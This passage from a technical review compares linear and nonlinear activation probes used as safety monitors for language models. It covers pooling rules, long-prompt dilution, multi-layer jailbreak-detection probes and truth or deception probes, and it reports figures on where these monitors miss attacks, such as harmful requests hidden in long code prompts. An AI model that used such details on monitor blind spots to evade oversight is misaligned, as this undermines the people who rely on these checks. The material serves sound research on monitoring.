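When McKenzie and colleagues compared pooling rules for detecting high-stakes situations, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but its lead was small, and softmax scored slightly higher on the test data. Last-token pooling did consistently badly. They suggest that whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, which would favour rules that use every token. Maximum and rolling-window pooling did almost as well as the best rules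 on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words were enough to identify the high-stakes cases.

Mean pooling performed best with little training data. It has no pooling weights to learn, whereas an attention probe has to learn both which tokens are relevant and the right direction from the same few labels.

The best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using probes as a first filter, where a false alarm leads only to a second check.

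Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They trained high-stakes probes on a subset of McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic data and tested them on real conversations:

| Probe | AUROC, data like the training set | AUROC, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.996 | 0.755 |
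| Logistic regression, mean | 0.993 | 0.774 |
| Best last-token probe | not the leader | 0.687 |

The attention probe was very slightly ahead in-distribution but slightly behind on the new data. Rules that use every token had a more robust advantage over last-token pooling. The exception was sycophancy, where the replies differed mainly in their final words and last-token probes did better. The best rule therefore depends on where in the text the evidence appears.

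EleutherAI found the same dependence across many classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety, using two small Gemma models. Mean pooling generally beat last-token pooling on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. On the first collection, an attention probe with one head had mixed results against mean pooling, while one with eight heads usually won. On the second, the eight-head probe was not clearly better than last-token pooling, although an attention probe can reproduce last-token pooling.

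The choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a probe's weights) also affected the comparison between attention probes and mean-pooled linear probes. EleutherAI fitted attention probes with AdamW, which is common for neural networks, but mean-pooled probes did better with LBFGS, an older method suited to smooth problems such as logistic regression. The eight-head attention probe always beat mean-pooled probes fitted with AdamW, but beat those fitted with LBFGS only most of the time. If both types of probe are fitted with AdamW, part of attention's apparent advantage may therefore come from a badly fitted baseline.

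*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to 600 reference activations and trains probes to reproduce a safety classifier's labels. Across six models and two datasets, a single-head attention probe consistently did worse than a matched linear probe with mean pooling. The paper suggests that harmful examples were too rare to teach the attention probe which tokens to attend to. But the probe still did worse when the imbalance was reduced, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

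### Why long texts are different

A text of a million tokens strains these rules in ways that a short test set won't reveal. Take a text in which one token scores +10 and every other token scores −0.1. Let the attention logit be 8 on the important token and 0 elsewhere. The important token then counts e⁸, or about 2,981, times as much as any other:

| Rule | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
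| Mean | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Attention | 7.5 | −0.07 |
| Rolling window, 10 tokens | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

Attention puts about 75% of its weight on the important token at 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% at a million, because the other 999,999 tokens together outweigh it. The score falls below zero at about 298,000 tokens.

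Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the logits always stay within a range of width δ, no token in a text of n tokens can get more than e^δ/n of the weight. For an important token to keep the same share when the text grows a thousandfold, its logit would have to rise by about 6.9 relative to the others. A probe's q is fixed after training, so the logits don't adjust to the length of the text.

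Veličković and colleagues measured an average range of 5.7 in the logits of Gemma 2B's attention heads on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. With that range, a single token could get at most about 7% of the attention weight. A probe could learn a wider range than the model's own heads.

Maximum pooling, which scores a text by its highest-scoring token, produces more false alarms on longer texts. If each token in harmless texts independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts would trigger a false alarm, compared with over 99.99% of million-token texts. Real token scores are correlated, so the increase would be less extreme, but a threshold chosen on short texts still may not work on long ones.

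### The Gemini experiments

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes mainly on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of compute. For testing, they hid harmful requests among code repositories. They also built harmless long prompts, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens, from ordinary coding requests.

Their solution to dilution is a rolling attention probe. It calculates attention separately within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest-scoring window:

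s = maxₜ [Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)]

Here j runs over the 10 tokens ending at t, and y is a transformed activation. The formula is for one head, and the default is ten heads. The important token is weighted against only nine others, however long the text is. In the example above, the score would be 9.97 at either length.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False positives on ordinary long prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
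|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.50% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.00% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The last row shows that ordinary attention can handle long prompts if it is trained on them, but training then cost 22 times as much. The rolling version got most of the benefit while training only on short prompts. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, but cost far more to run.

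The weighted error covers nine test sets, including short attacks, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and legitimate security questions. The published totals match a calculation that averages the errors within three groups, then weights false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, missed attacks by 5 and false alarms on legitimate security questions by 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are, but they also affect the ranking. The linear probe with a moving average comes last mainly because of its false alarms on long prompts. It would rank above the mean-pooled version if missed attacks were weighted by 8 instead of 5.

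Random initialisation also affects the results, so Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points (seeds). They kept the seed with the lowest validation error and reported its test error. This lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average compared with the median seed, and by 0.3 points for the median kind of probe. Changing the kind of probe had a larger effect. With median seeds, error ranged from 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe to 2.5% for the best design. Rolling attention also beat ordinary attention in more than 99% of resamplings of the seeds. The differences among the best few designs were too small to rank them.

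Besides pooling differently, these attention probes, unlike the linear probes, first pass each activation through a two-layer MLP of width 100, which produces the y in the formula. The gap between "linear, mean" and "attention" therefore combines the effects of a nonlinear classifier and a different pooling rule. Kramár and colleagues define a mean-pooled MLP probe that could have separated the two, but neither their main results nor their additional tests on Gemma-2-9B include it.

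The two linear probes in the table share the same weights and differ only in pooling and threshold. On previously known jailbreaks, all in short prompts, the share missed fell from 70.48% to 2.95%, while false alarms on ordinary short prompts stayed at about 1%. The linear scores evidently contained much of the needed evidence, and averaging them obscured it. However, false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about security rose from 8% to 75%. Long-prompt misses fell from 87.88% with attention to 3.03% with rolling attention. Both probes use the MLP, so adding an MLP can't explain that drop.

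The tests on Gemma-2-9B give another reason for caution about the linear baseline. Over 12 datasets, attention probes reached a median AUROC of 0.975, against 0.944 for logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe reached 0.814, which they attribute to training settings tuned for much larger probes. The logistic regression reads the last token instead of averaging over tokens, so the gap between it and the attention probes mixes differences in pooling, fitting and the added MLP.

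### Covariance pooling

Averaging activations across tokens discards information about which features occurred together in the same token. Suppose one text has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has two with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both average to (0.5, 0.5), so no classifier applied to the mean can tell the texts apart, however flexible it is.

Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) proposes averaging the products of coordinates instead:

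C = (1/n) Σₜ hₜhₜᵀ

The entry of C in row i and column j is the product of a token's coordinates i and j, averaged over tokens. For the two features in the example, this entry is 0.5 in the first text and 0 in the second. Strictly, C is a second moment, not a covariance, because the method doesn't subtract the mean.

A linear probe on C gives the same score as applying a quadratic probe with only pair terms to each token and averaging the results. It is therefore nonlinear in each token's activations, unlike a mean-pooled linear probe. But a gain from C wouldn't prove that the concept needs pairs of features, because C also captures how much a single linear feature varies across a text. For example, a feature that is +1 in half the tokens and −1 in the rest has a mean of zero, but its average square is 1.

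C has as many distinct entries as a full quadratic probe has pairs, so Goodfire projects each activation into two smaller spaces, using learned matrices L and R, before multiplying:

M = (1/n) Σₜ (Lᵀhₜ)(Rᵀhₜ)ᵀ

The reported tests used a DNA model. The method improved R², the share of variation explained, by 52.9% over mean pooling when predicting signals such as how accessible a stretch of DNA is. Goodfire describes the experiments as small-scale, and none tested truth, deception or any other safety label. The method may still suit targets that depend on two features occurring in the same token, such as a dangerous substance and an instruction to make it.

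### Reading several layers

Most of the probes described so far read one layer. The probe in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) first combines the token representations within each layer into one vector, then combines the layers' vectors and applies a linear classifier to the result.

They tried three rules, using the same one at both steps. Direct pooling takes a mean or maximum in each coordinate. Scoring attention learns a weight for each token and each layer. Multi-head self-attention compares every token with every other token before pooling, so it can respond to combinations of tokens. On Llama-3.2-3B, the F1 scores were:

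| Rule | Added parameters | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Scoring attention | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

On ToxicChat, a dataset of user prompts labelled for toxicity, the order was the same for two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The more complex rules also held up better on the second dataset, so the added flexibility didn't make the probe more fragile in this case.

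Meyoyan and Del Corro changed the token rule and the layer rule together, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The scoring attention is also not very selective. It maps each logit to the range from −1 to 1, so one token can get at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a 1,000-token text, no token can get more than about 0.7% of the total weight. The result is still quite close to an average over tokens, so some of the gain may come from weighting the layers.

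A probe can also keep the layers separate by joining their activations into one long vector. For L layers, the score of token t is:

zₜ = b + w₁·h(1, t) + w₂·h(2, t) + … + w_L·h(L, t)

A probe on the concatenated activations of all layers is still linear, but it can use differences between layers, which a probe on one layer can't. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a probe with weights u on layer 20 and −u on layer 19 measures only what layer 20 added. For a 46-layer model with 4,096 coordinates per layer, the probe needs 188,416 weights.

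In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used this design to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, training a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe has to score a reply while the model is writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared beginning.

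Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that an isolated spike matters less, and they weighted each position's loss by the exponential of its averaged score. Positions with low scores then contribute little to the loss, even in a harmful exchange, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window, and an exchange is flagged if the score crosses the threshold at any point. This rule resembles Kramár and colleagues' linear probe with a moving average, except that the training here accounts for the rule. Removing either change let more attacks through, and removing both let the most through.

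The all-layer probe let through roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 attempts by human testers to get harmful answers, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Every version with fewer layers did worse. The probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone. A version of this combination guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

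Later layers are nonlinear functions of earlier ones, so a linear probe across all layers can use products and thresholds that the language model has already computed. The gain from extra layers therefore doesn't show that the concept is linearly represented at any single layer.

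## Training-set size, regularisation and tuning

Researchers can compare linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations and disagree about which is better, because accuracy also depends on how they fitted each probe. The number of training examples, the penalty on large weights and the amount of tuning can each create or hide a gap in accuracy between the two kinds of probe.

### More coordinates than examples

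A linear probe can separate a few hundred training examples under almost any labelling because it has far more weights than there are examples. For example, fitting 400 texts with 4,096 coordinates each means satisfying 400 equations with 4,096 weights.

Perfect separation remains possible well beyond 4,096 examples. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) describes an older result by Cover about large random datasets with random labels. A flat boundary almost certainly separates the classes if the number of examples is less than twice the number of coordinates, and almost certainly doesn't if it is more. For 4,096 coordinates, the threshold is about 8,200 examples.

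Below that limit, an MLP can't beat a linear probe on the training set, because the linear probe can already score perfectly. Any difference on held-out texts comes from which of the many perfect solutions training finds for each probe. An MLP has more such solutions, and the one training finds depends more on the particular examples and the random starting weights.

Even the simplest probe performs worse when training data is scarce. If each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 and the true class averages are 3 apart, a probe using the exact mass-mean direction has an AUROC of 0.98. If that direction is estimated from 200 examples per class, the error in each coordinate is only about 0.1, but over 4,096 coordinates the errors form a vector of length 6.4, more than twice the true difference. AUROC on new texts falls to about 0.82. With 10,000 examples per class,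 it returns to 0.98. Real coordinates are correlated, so the exact loss will differ, but a probe with a million parameters has many more values to estimate, each subject to such errors. A curved boundary is worth using only if it improves performance more than these extra errors reduce it.

Separable data also leaves logistic regression without a best answer. As *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains, a finite solution exists only if no flat boundary separates the two classes. Once a boundary gets every example right, doubling all the weights makes each prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights can grow forever. The usual remedy is regularisation, here a penalty on the squared weights:

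minimise: loss + |w|² / (2C)

A small C means a strong penalty. Many papers use C = 1.0, the default in scikit-learn, which sums the loss over all examples. The penalty at a given C therefore has less influence as the training set grows.

### The Gaussian case

A short derivation shows why a linear probe is enough for Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix. If class k has mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ, the log of its density at activation h is:

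log p(h | k) = −½(h − μₖ)ᵀΣₖ⁻¹(h − μₖ) − ½ log det Σₖ + constant

The best possible score is the difference between the two classes' log densities. Expanding the brackets and subtracting gives:

s = ½hᵀ(Σ₋⁻¹ − Σ₊⁻¹)h + (Σ₊⁻¹μ₊ − Σ₋⁻¹μ₋)·h + constant

This is a quadratic probe. If the two covariances are equal, the first term vanishes and leaves a linear probe:

s = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)·h + constant

This is the covariance-corrected mass-mean probe, also called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). The constant depends on the class means and on how common each class is. It affects the threshold but not the AUROC.

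In practice Σ must be estimated, and an estimate from limited data can be badly wrong. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) reports that for activations with 3,072 coordinates and 20,000 examples, the estimated variances run from 0.37 to 1.94 even if every direction has a true variance of 1. Inverting the matrix then gives too much weight to the directions whose variance was underestimated. With 4,096 coordinates and 5,000 examples, the same calculation gives a range of 0.009 to 3.6, so some directions get about 400 times the weight of others when all should count equally. With fewer examples than coordinates, some estimated variances are zero and the matrix has no inverse.

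Shrinkage stabilises the estimate and is equivalent to the earlier remedy of adding a constant to its diagonal:

Σ(α) = (1 − α)Σ̂ + αvI

Here Σ̂ is the raw estimate, v is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary LDA, and α = 1 gives the mass-mean probe. A popular formula by Ledoit and Wolf gives the α that should produce the most accurate covariance matrix, which isn't always the best α for classification. *Cross-validation based Nonlinear Shrinkage* (Bartz, 2016) shows that the formula gives the same α whether the classes differ along a direction of high or low variance, although the two cases need different amounts of shrinkage. LDA with automatic shrinkage can therefore perform worse than the best linear probe, so a nonlinear probe may outperform it without using any nonlinear structure.

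Quadratic probes built this way are harder to fit because they need a separate covariance matrix for each class. *Core Shrinkage Covariance Estimation for Matrix-variate Data* (2022) notes that mixing each class's own matrix with the shared one often works better when there are few examples relative to dimensions. In its example, which sorts recordings into ten words, each class's own matrix got only about a third of the weight. A researcher with limited data may therefore do better by moving most of the way towards a flat boundary, even when the true one is curved.

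### A mean shift in hallucination data

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that hallucination probes have become more complex than necessary, largely because of this estimation problem. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples each: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two sets of dialogues, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial.

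The models didn't write the answers. In this paired design, the datasets supply both factual and hallucinated answers, and the probe reads the activation at the last token of each. Lee, Seo and Lim trained on four-fifths of the examples, tested on the rest, and rotated the fifths. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mass-mean direction alone | 0.834 |
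| Mass-mean direction plus four others | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, C = 0.001 | 0.952 |
| MLP, 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mass-mean direction | 0.499 |

The gap between the mass-mean probe and the best logistic regression is 0.118, and LDA with shrinkage closes 0.086 of it, or about 73%. This shows how much a linear probe gains by cancelling unrelated variation. Lee, Seo and Lim conclude that the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating covariance and not nonlinear structure, but the 73% can't measure nonlinearity because the probes at both ends of the gap are linear. Shrinkage is needed because each TruthfulQA training set has about 3,300 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates in any of the three models, so plain LDA isn't defined.

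The collapse to 0.499 is also less informative than it looks, because logistic regression would fail in this way on any dataset, including one with a strong nonlinear signal such as the product label described earlier. Removing the mass-mean direction from every activation makes the two class averages identical. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the logistic loss is proportional to the difference between those averages, so the slope is zero and zero weights are already the best solution. A fairer test would have trained a nonlinear probe on the modified activations.

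The MLP result is better evidence. The MLP was within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations. Lee, Seo and Lim also found that the two classes' largest variances were nearly equal on TruthfulQA. This fits the shared-covariance case but doesn't prove it, because two classes can have equally large variances in different directions.

They report that logistic regression also matched or beat twelve alternative designs. Eleven of these scored between 0.680 and 0.890 on this task. The twelfth only transfers a probe between datasets, so it has no score. Many of the eleven discard most of the activation. One keeps just 12 numbers describing how the activation's length changes from layer to layer. The poor scores of such designs are weak evidence about nonlinear probes that read the whole activation.

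For anyone comparing probes, the most useful result in the paper is probably a check on regularisation. Using instruction-tuned models, Lee, Seo and Lim changed C for the linear probe:

| Layer | Linear, C = 1.0 | Linear, C = 0.001 | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| Last layer | 0.889 | 0.921 | 0.908 |

With the common default penalty, the MLP scores higher than the linear probe by 0.015 at the best layer and 0.019 at the last. With the stronger penalty, it scores lower by 0.007 and 0.013. A researcher who used only the default would have found an apparent nonlinear signal at both layers.

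The MLP's score depends just as much on its design and fitting. On the base models, an older MLP design called SAPLMA scored 0.919 at the layers where Lee, Seo and Lim's MLP scored 0.952. This gap between two MLPs using the same activations is far larger than the gap between the better MLP and a linear probe.

These results all concern answers supplied to the model. In a small test, Lee, Seo and Lim took the mass-mean direction from supplied answers and applied it to 817 TruthfulQA answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. A linear probe trained on generated answers might still work well, so this doesn't show that the signal in those answers is nonlinear, but parity on supplied answers can't be assumed to hold for generated ones. True and false supplied answers may also differ in style. Length alone reached an AUROC of only 0.51–0.61, so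 it can't explain the probes' success, but Lee, Seo and Lim acknowledge that they can't exclude other cues.

### Does more data close the gap?

If poor covariance estimates explain the advantage of nonlinear probes, that advantage should disappear with enough data. Bhandari and colleagues tested this on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 20,000 trivia questions up to 32 times. The researchers then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to detect whether the added word was right. This gave 643,000 training examples for Gemma-2 and 1.22 million for each of the other two. The AUROCs on new questions were:

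| Model | LDA, 20,000 examples | LDA, all examples | MLP, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | not reported | 0.711 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.732 |

Training LDA on all the data closed 41% of its gap with the MLP for Llama and 25% for Qwen, so a comparison that gave LDA only the smaller sample would have greatly overstated the MLP's advantage. Shrinkage then changed AUROC by at most 0.01, and the MLP stayed 0.05 to 0.10 ahead. The formula somewhat underestimates estimation error here because many examples come from the same question and aren't independent. But Bhandari and colleagues also tried 15 values of α and chose the best on validation data, which didn't help much either.

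The label might explain the rest of the gap, which covariance error does not. It is positive when "True" is added to a correct answer or "False" to a wrong one. This is the product label again, so an MLP could beat a linear probe even if the activation stored correctness and the added word as two separate linear features. Bhandari and colleagues chose this label because neither the answer's length nor the added word can predict it alone. They acknowledge that the MLP may be combining the two features itself.

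They also tuned the probes unevenly. For the MLP, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes at every layer and kept the version with the best validation AUROC, but they left logistic regression at C = 1.0. Logistic regression scored 0.03 to 0.04 below LDA on validation data in all three models. Since both are linear, this suggests that a better linear fit was available. LDA is therefore the fairer baseline here, though it too may understate what a linear probe can do.

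### Many datasets, few examples and wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues offer a broader comparison. They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety, such as whether a headline made the front page or a message is spam. They then trained five kinds of probe on the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using up to 1,024 examples per task:

- logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights
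- logistic regression on activations compressed to at most 100 dimensions
- nearest neighbours, which looks up the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- an MLP with one to three hidden layers

With balanced classes and the full training set, logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other method.

Each method was tuned over ten settings. For logistic regression, these were values of C spanning 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. For the MLP, they were random picks from a grid of 225 combinations of depth, width, learning rate and weight penalty, so the search covered less than 5% of the grid. None of the MLPs had more than 64 units in a layer. The MLP might have done best on a few more tasks with a longer search, though someone building a probe on a small budget would face the same problem.

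Kantamneni and colleagues also made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. They did this to test sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a longer vector made mostly of zeros. Probes on these vectors brought no average improvement over the ordinary methods. The experiments pool the five ordinary probes or use logistic regression alone, so they don't show whether an MLP performs better or worse than a linear probe under these conditions.

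These experiments show that choosing a probe becomes hard when training data is scarce or mislabelled. With very few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, so validation couldn't separate them. With flipped labels, the validation labels were wrong too, and Kantamneni and colleagues stopped using them to choose between methods. Unbalanced datasets also contain few examples of the rarer class. If 5% of 1,024 examples are positive, there are only about 51 positives. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 coordinates, far more than the 1,024 training examples, so a linear probe without a penalty can memorise every flipped label, just as an MLP can.

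When data is very scarce, even an ordinary linear probe can be too flexible. Lee, Seo and Lim found that with 200 examples or fewer, logistic regression on the whole activation did worse than a probe restricted to three directions chosen for how closely they track the label. By 500 examples, the full probe did better.

Weak baselines can also make a method look better than it is. In one test by Kantamneni and colleagues, probes that pooled sparse-autoencoder features over all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers chose between last-token and pooled methods for both kinds of probe, including an attention probe among the ordinary ones.

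### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison tunes both probes carefully, using validation data kept separate from the test set. Oldfield and colleagues did this by trying a range of settings for the linear probe and running a separate search for each MLP. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) kept logistic regression at C = 1.0 and trained its MLP for 20 passes through the data, with no early stopping. Fixed settings like these could favour either probe, and readers can't tell which.

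Hollinsworth and colleagues trained linear and MLP deception probes on the same six layers with the same objective and optimisation settings. Using identical settings removes some accidental differences between the probes, but the settings can still suit one probe better than the other, as EleutherAI's comparison of optimisers showed.

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of classifier. In Lee, Seo and Lim's experiments, logistic regression averaged 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle one and 0.952 at the best one. Researchers should pick the layer on validation data, as Bhandari and colleagues did, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck. Taking the highest score also helps an MLP more than a linear probe if the MLP's scores vary more from layer to layer. The bias from choosing the layer on test scores can be small when there is plenty of data, and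 Lee, Seo and Lim put theirs at no more than 0.010.

Linear and nonlinear probes can each use their best layer if the goal is to choose a detector, but they should use the same layer if the goal is to study how a concept is stored. Otherwise, a difference in their results could come from the layer as well as the type of probe. Bhandari and colleagues' result for Qwen, for example, compares an MLP at layer 20 with LDA at layer 11.

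All examples made from one question should be kept together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe can do well by recognising the question, and a more flexible probe may be better at that. An MLP's result depends on its random seed, so comparisons should use its average over several runs. Reporting only its best run would give it extra chances that a linear probe doesn't get.

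### How large a gap could be luck?

A test set is a sample, so a different set of texts would give a different AUROC. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) gives a standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil for the size of this variation. For AUROC A, with n examples in each class and no tied scores, the standard error (SE) is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / (n − 1)²

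Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

With A = 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The standard error is about 0.024 with 200 examples per class, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.80. It is 0.056 with 40 examples per class and 0.011 with 1,000. Many reported gaps between linear and nonlinear probes are smaller than 0.024.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear and MLP probes on three models and four datasets, and the two were within 0.01 AUROC of each other in all 12 cases. But each dataset had only 400 items, 80 of them for testing. At the AUROC of 0.914 that both probes reached for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the standard error is about 0.03. Aiersilan also picked each probe's best layer by the same AUROC that the paper reports. In six of the 12 cases both probes scored at least 0.997, so the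 MLP could hardly have done better than the linear probe. The other six cases are consistent with parity, but they don't rule out a modest advantage for either probe.

The standard error of one AUROC is, however, the wrong yardstick for a difference between two probes tested on the same texts. If the test set happens to contain unusually hard texts, both scores fall together and the difference changes much less. If the two AUROCs have equal standard errors and a correlation of ρ, then:

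SE of the difference = SE × √(2(1 − ρ))

When two probes are scored on separate test sets, ρ is 0. If each score has a standard error of 0.024, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.035, and a gap of 0.03 would be weak evidence that one probe ranks such texts better. On a shared test set with ρ = 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only 0.011, and the same gap would be strong evidence.

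*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes two ways to compare methods whose results are correlated because they were scored on the same test set. DeLong's test estimates the correlation from the two sets of scores. A paired bootstrap resamples the test set with replacement many times, records the difference between the two methods on each resample, and uses these differences to calculate an interval. Neither procedure accounts for variation from the training set or random seed, so researchers still need repeated fits.

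Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a much stricter test of a difference than a paired test. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on medical statements in four styles, such as textbook prose and clinical notes. The MLP improved AUROC by an average of 0.037 on facts it hadn't seen. The 95% intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, and the paper concludes that a linear direction approximates the signal well. But when two scores are equally precise, their intervals separate only if the gap is almost four times the standard error of either score. If the scores had a correlation of 0.9, a paired test would need less than a quarter of that gap. An earlier version of the evaluation also favoured the MLP on average in all four styles, by 0.011 to 0.039.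 This pattern looks more like a small real advantage than parity, and a paired test on the existing scores could help settle the question.

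## Truthfulness and hallucination

Most direct comparisons of linear and MLP probes for truth find that the two perform about equally well. The exceptions favor linear probes in some cases and MLPs in others, and the comparisons with the largest gaps have problems with their labels, samples or fitting that could explain the difference.

### From an MLP to a truth direction

One of the first truth probes was an MLP. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b or Llama-2-7b and gave the activations to an MLP with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained the MLP on five topics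 at a time and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, with Llama 2 ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

As one baseline, Azaria and Mitchell trained the same MLP on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. They also showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to judge new statements, and they checked whether OPT assigned a statement a higher probability after "It is true that" or "It is false that". These baselines all averaged 54–56%, so OPT's activations held information about truth that prompting failed to elicit. But Azaria and Mitchell didn't test a linear probe on those activations, so the experiment doesn't show that reading this information required an MLP.

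They also retrained the MLP on shuffled labels. It reached only 62.5% accuracy on its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, and they concluded that it lacked the capacity to overfit completely. That is unlikely, because the MLP has about 1.09 million parameters and trained on at most 5,472 statements, few enough for even a linear probe to fit random labels. A more likely reason for the low accuracy is that training lasted only five passes through the data.

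Later papers kept this MLP as a standard nonlinear baseline. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a study of reworded statements, uses the same layers and five passes. It mixes all topics in the training and test data, however, which should make the basic test easier. Lee, Seo and Lim outperformed this SAPLMA design with their own MLP, so a linear probe that beats SAPLMA hasn't necessarily beaten MLPs in general.

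Marks and Tegmark tested linear probes later in 2023. Before training any probes, they plotted LLaMA-2's activations along the two directions of greatest variance. True and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. They then trained probes using logistic regression, mass-mean probing and contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels from pairs of statements that can't both be true. With all three methods, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly labelled over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

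This was strong evidence that a flat boundary can be enough for simple statements. Marks and Tegmark didn't train an MLP, so they couldn't tell whether one would do better. Their review of earlier work also describes Azaria and Mitchell's probe as logistic regression, which obscures the difference between the two papers.

One of their plots shows how a linear probe could do worse than an MLP. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a position that indicated truth for one kind of statement indicated falsehood for the other. If the model had encoded nothing else about truth, a probe would have had to multiply position by statement type to recover the label, and a linear probe would have scored 0.5 on an even mix. The linear probes trained on both kinds still worked on Spanish vocabulary, so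 the model must also have had a less visible direction that the two kinds shared. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the visible directions agreed. An MLP's advantage may therefore depend on model size and the mix of statements.

### Answers supplied by a benchmark

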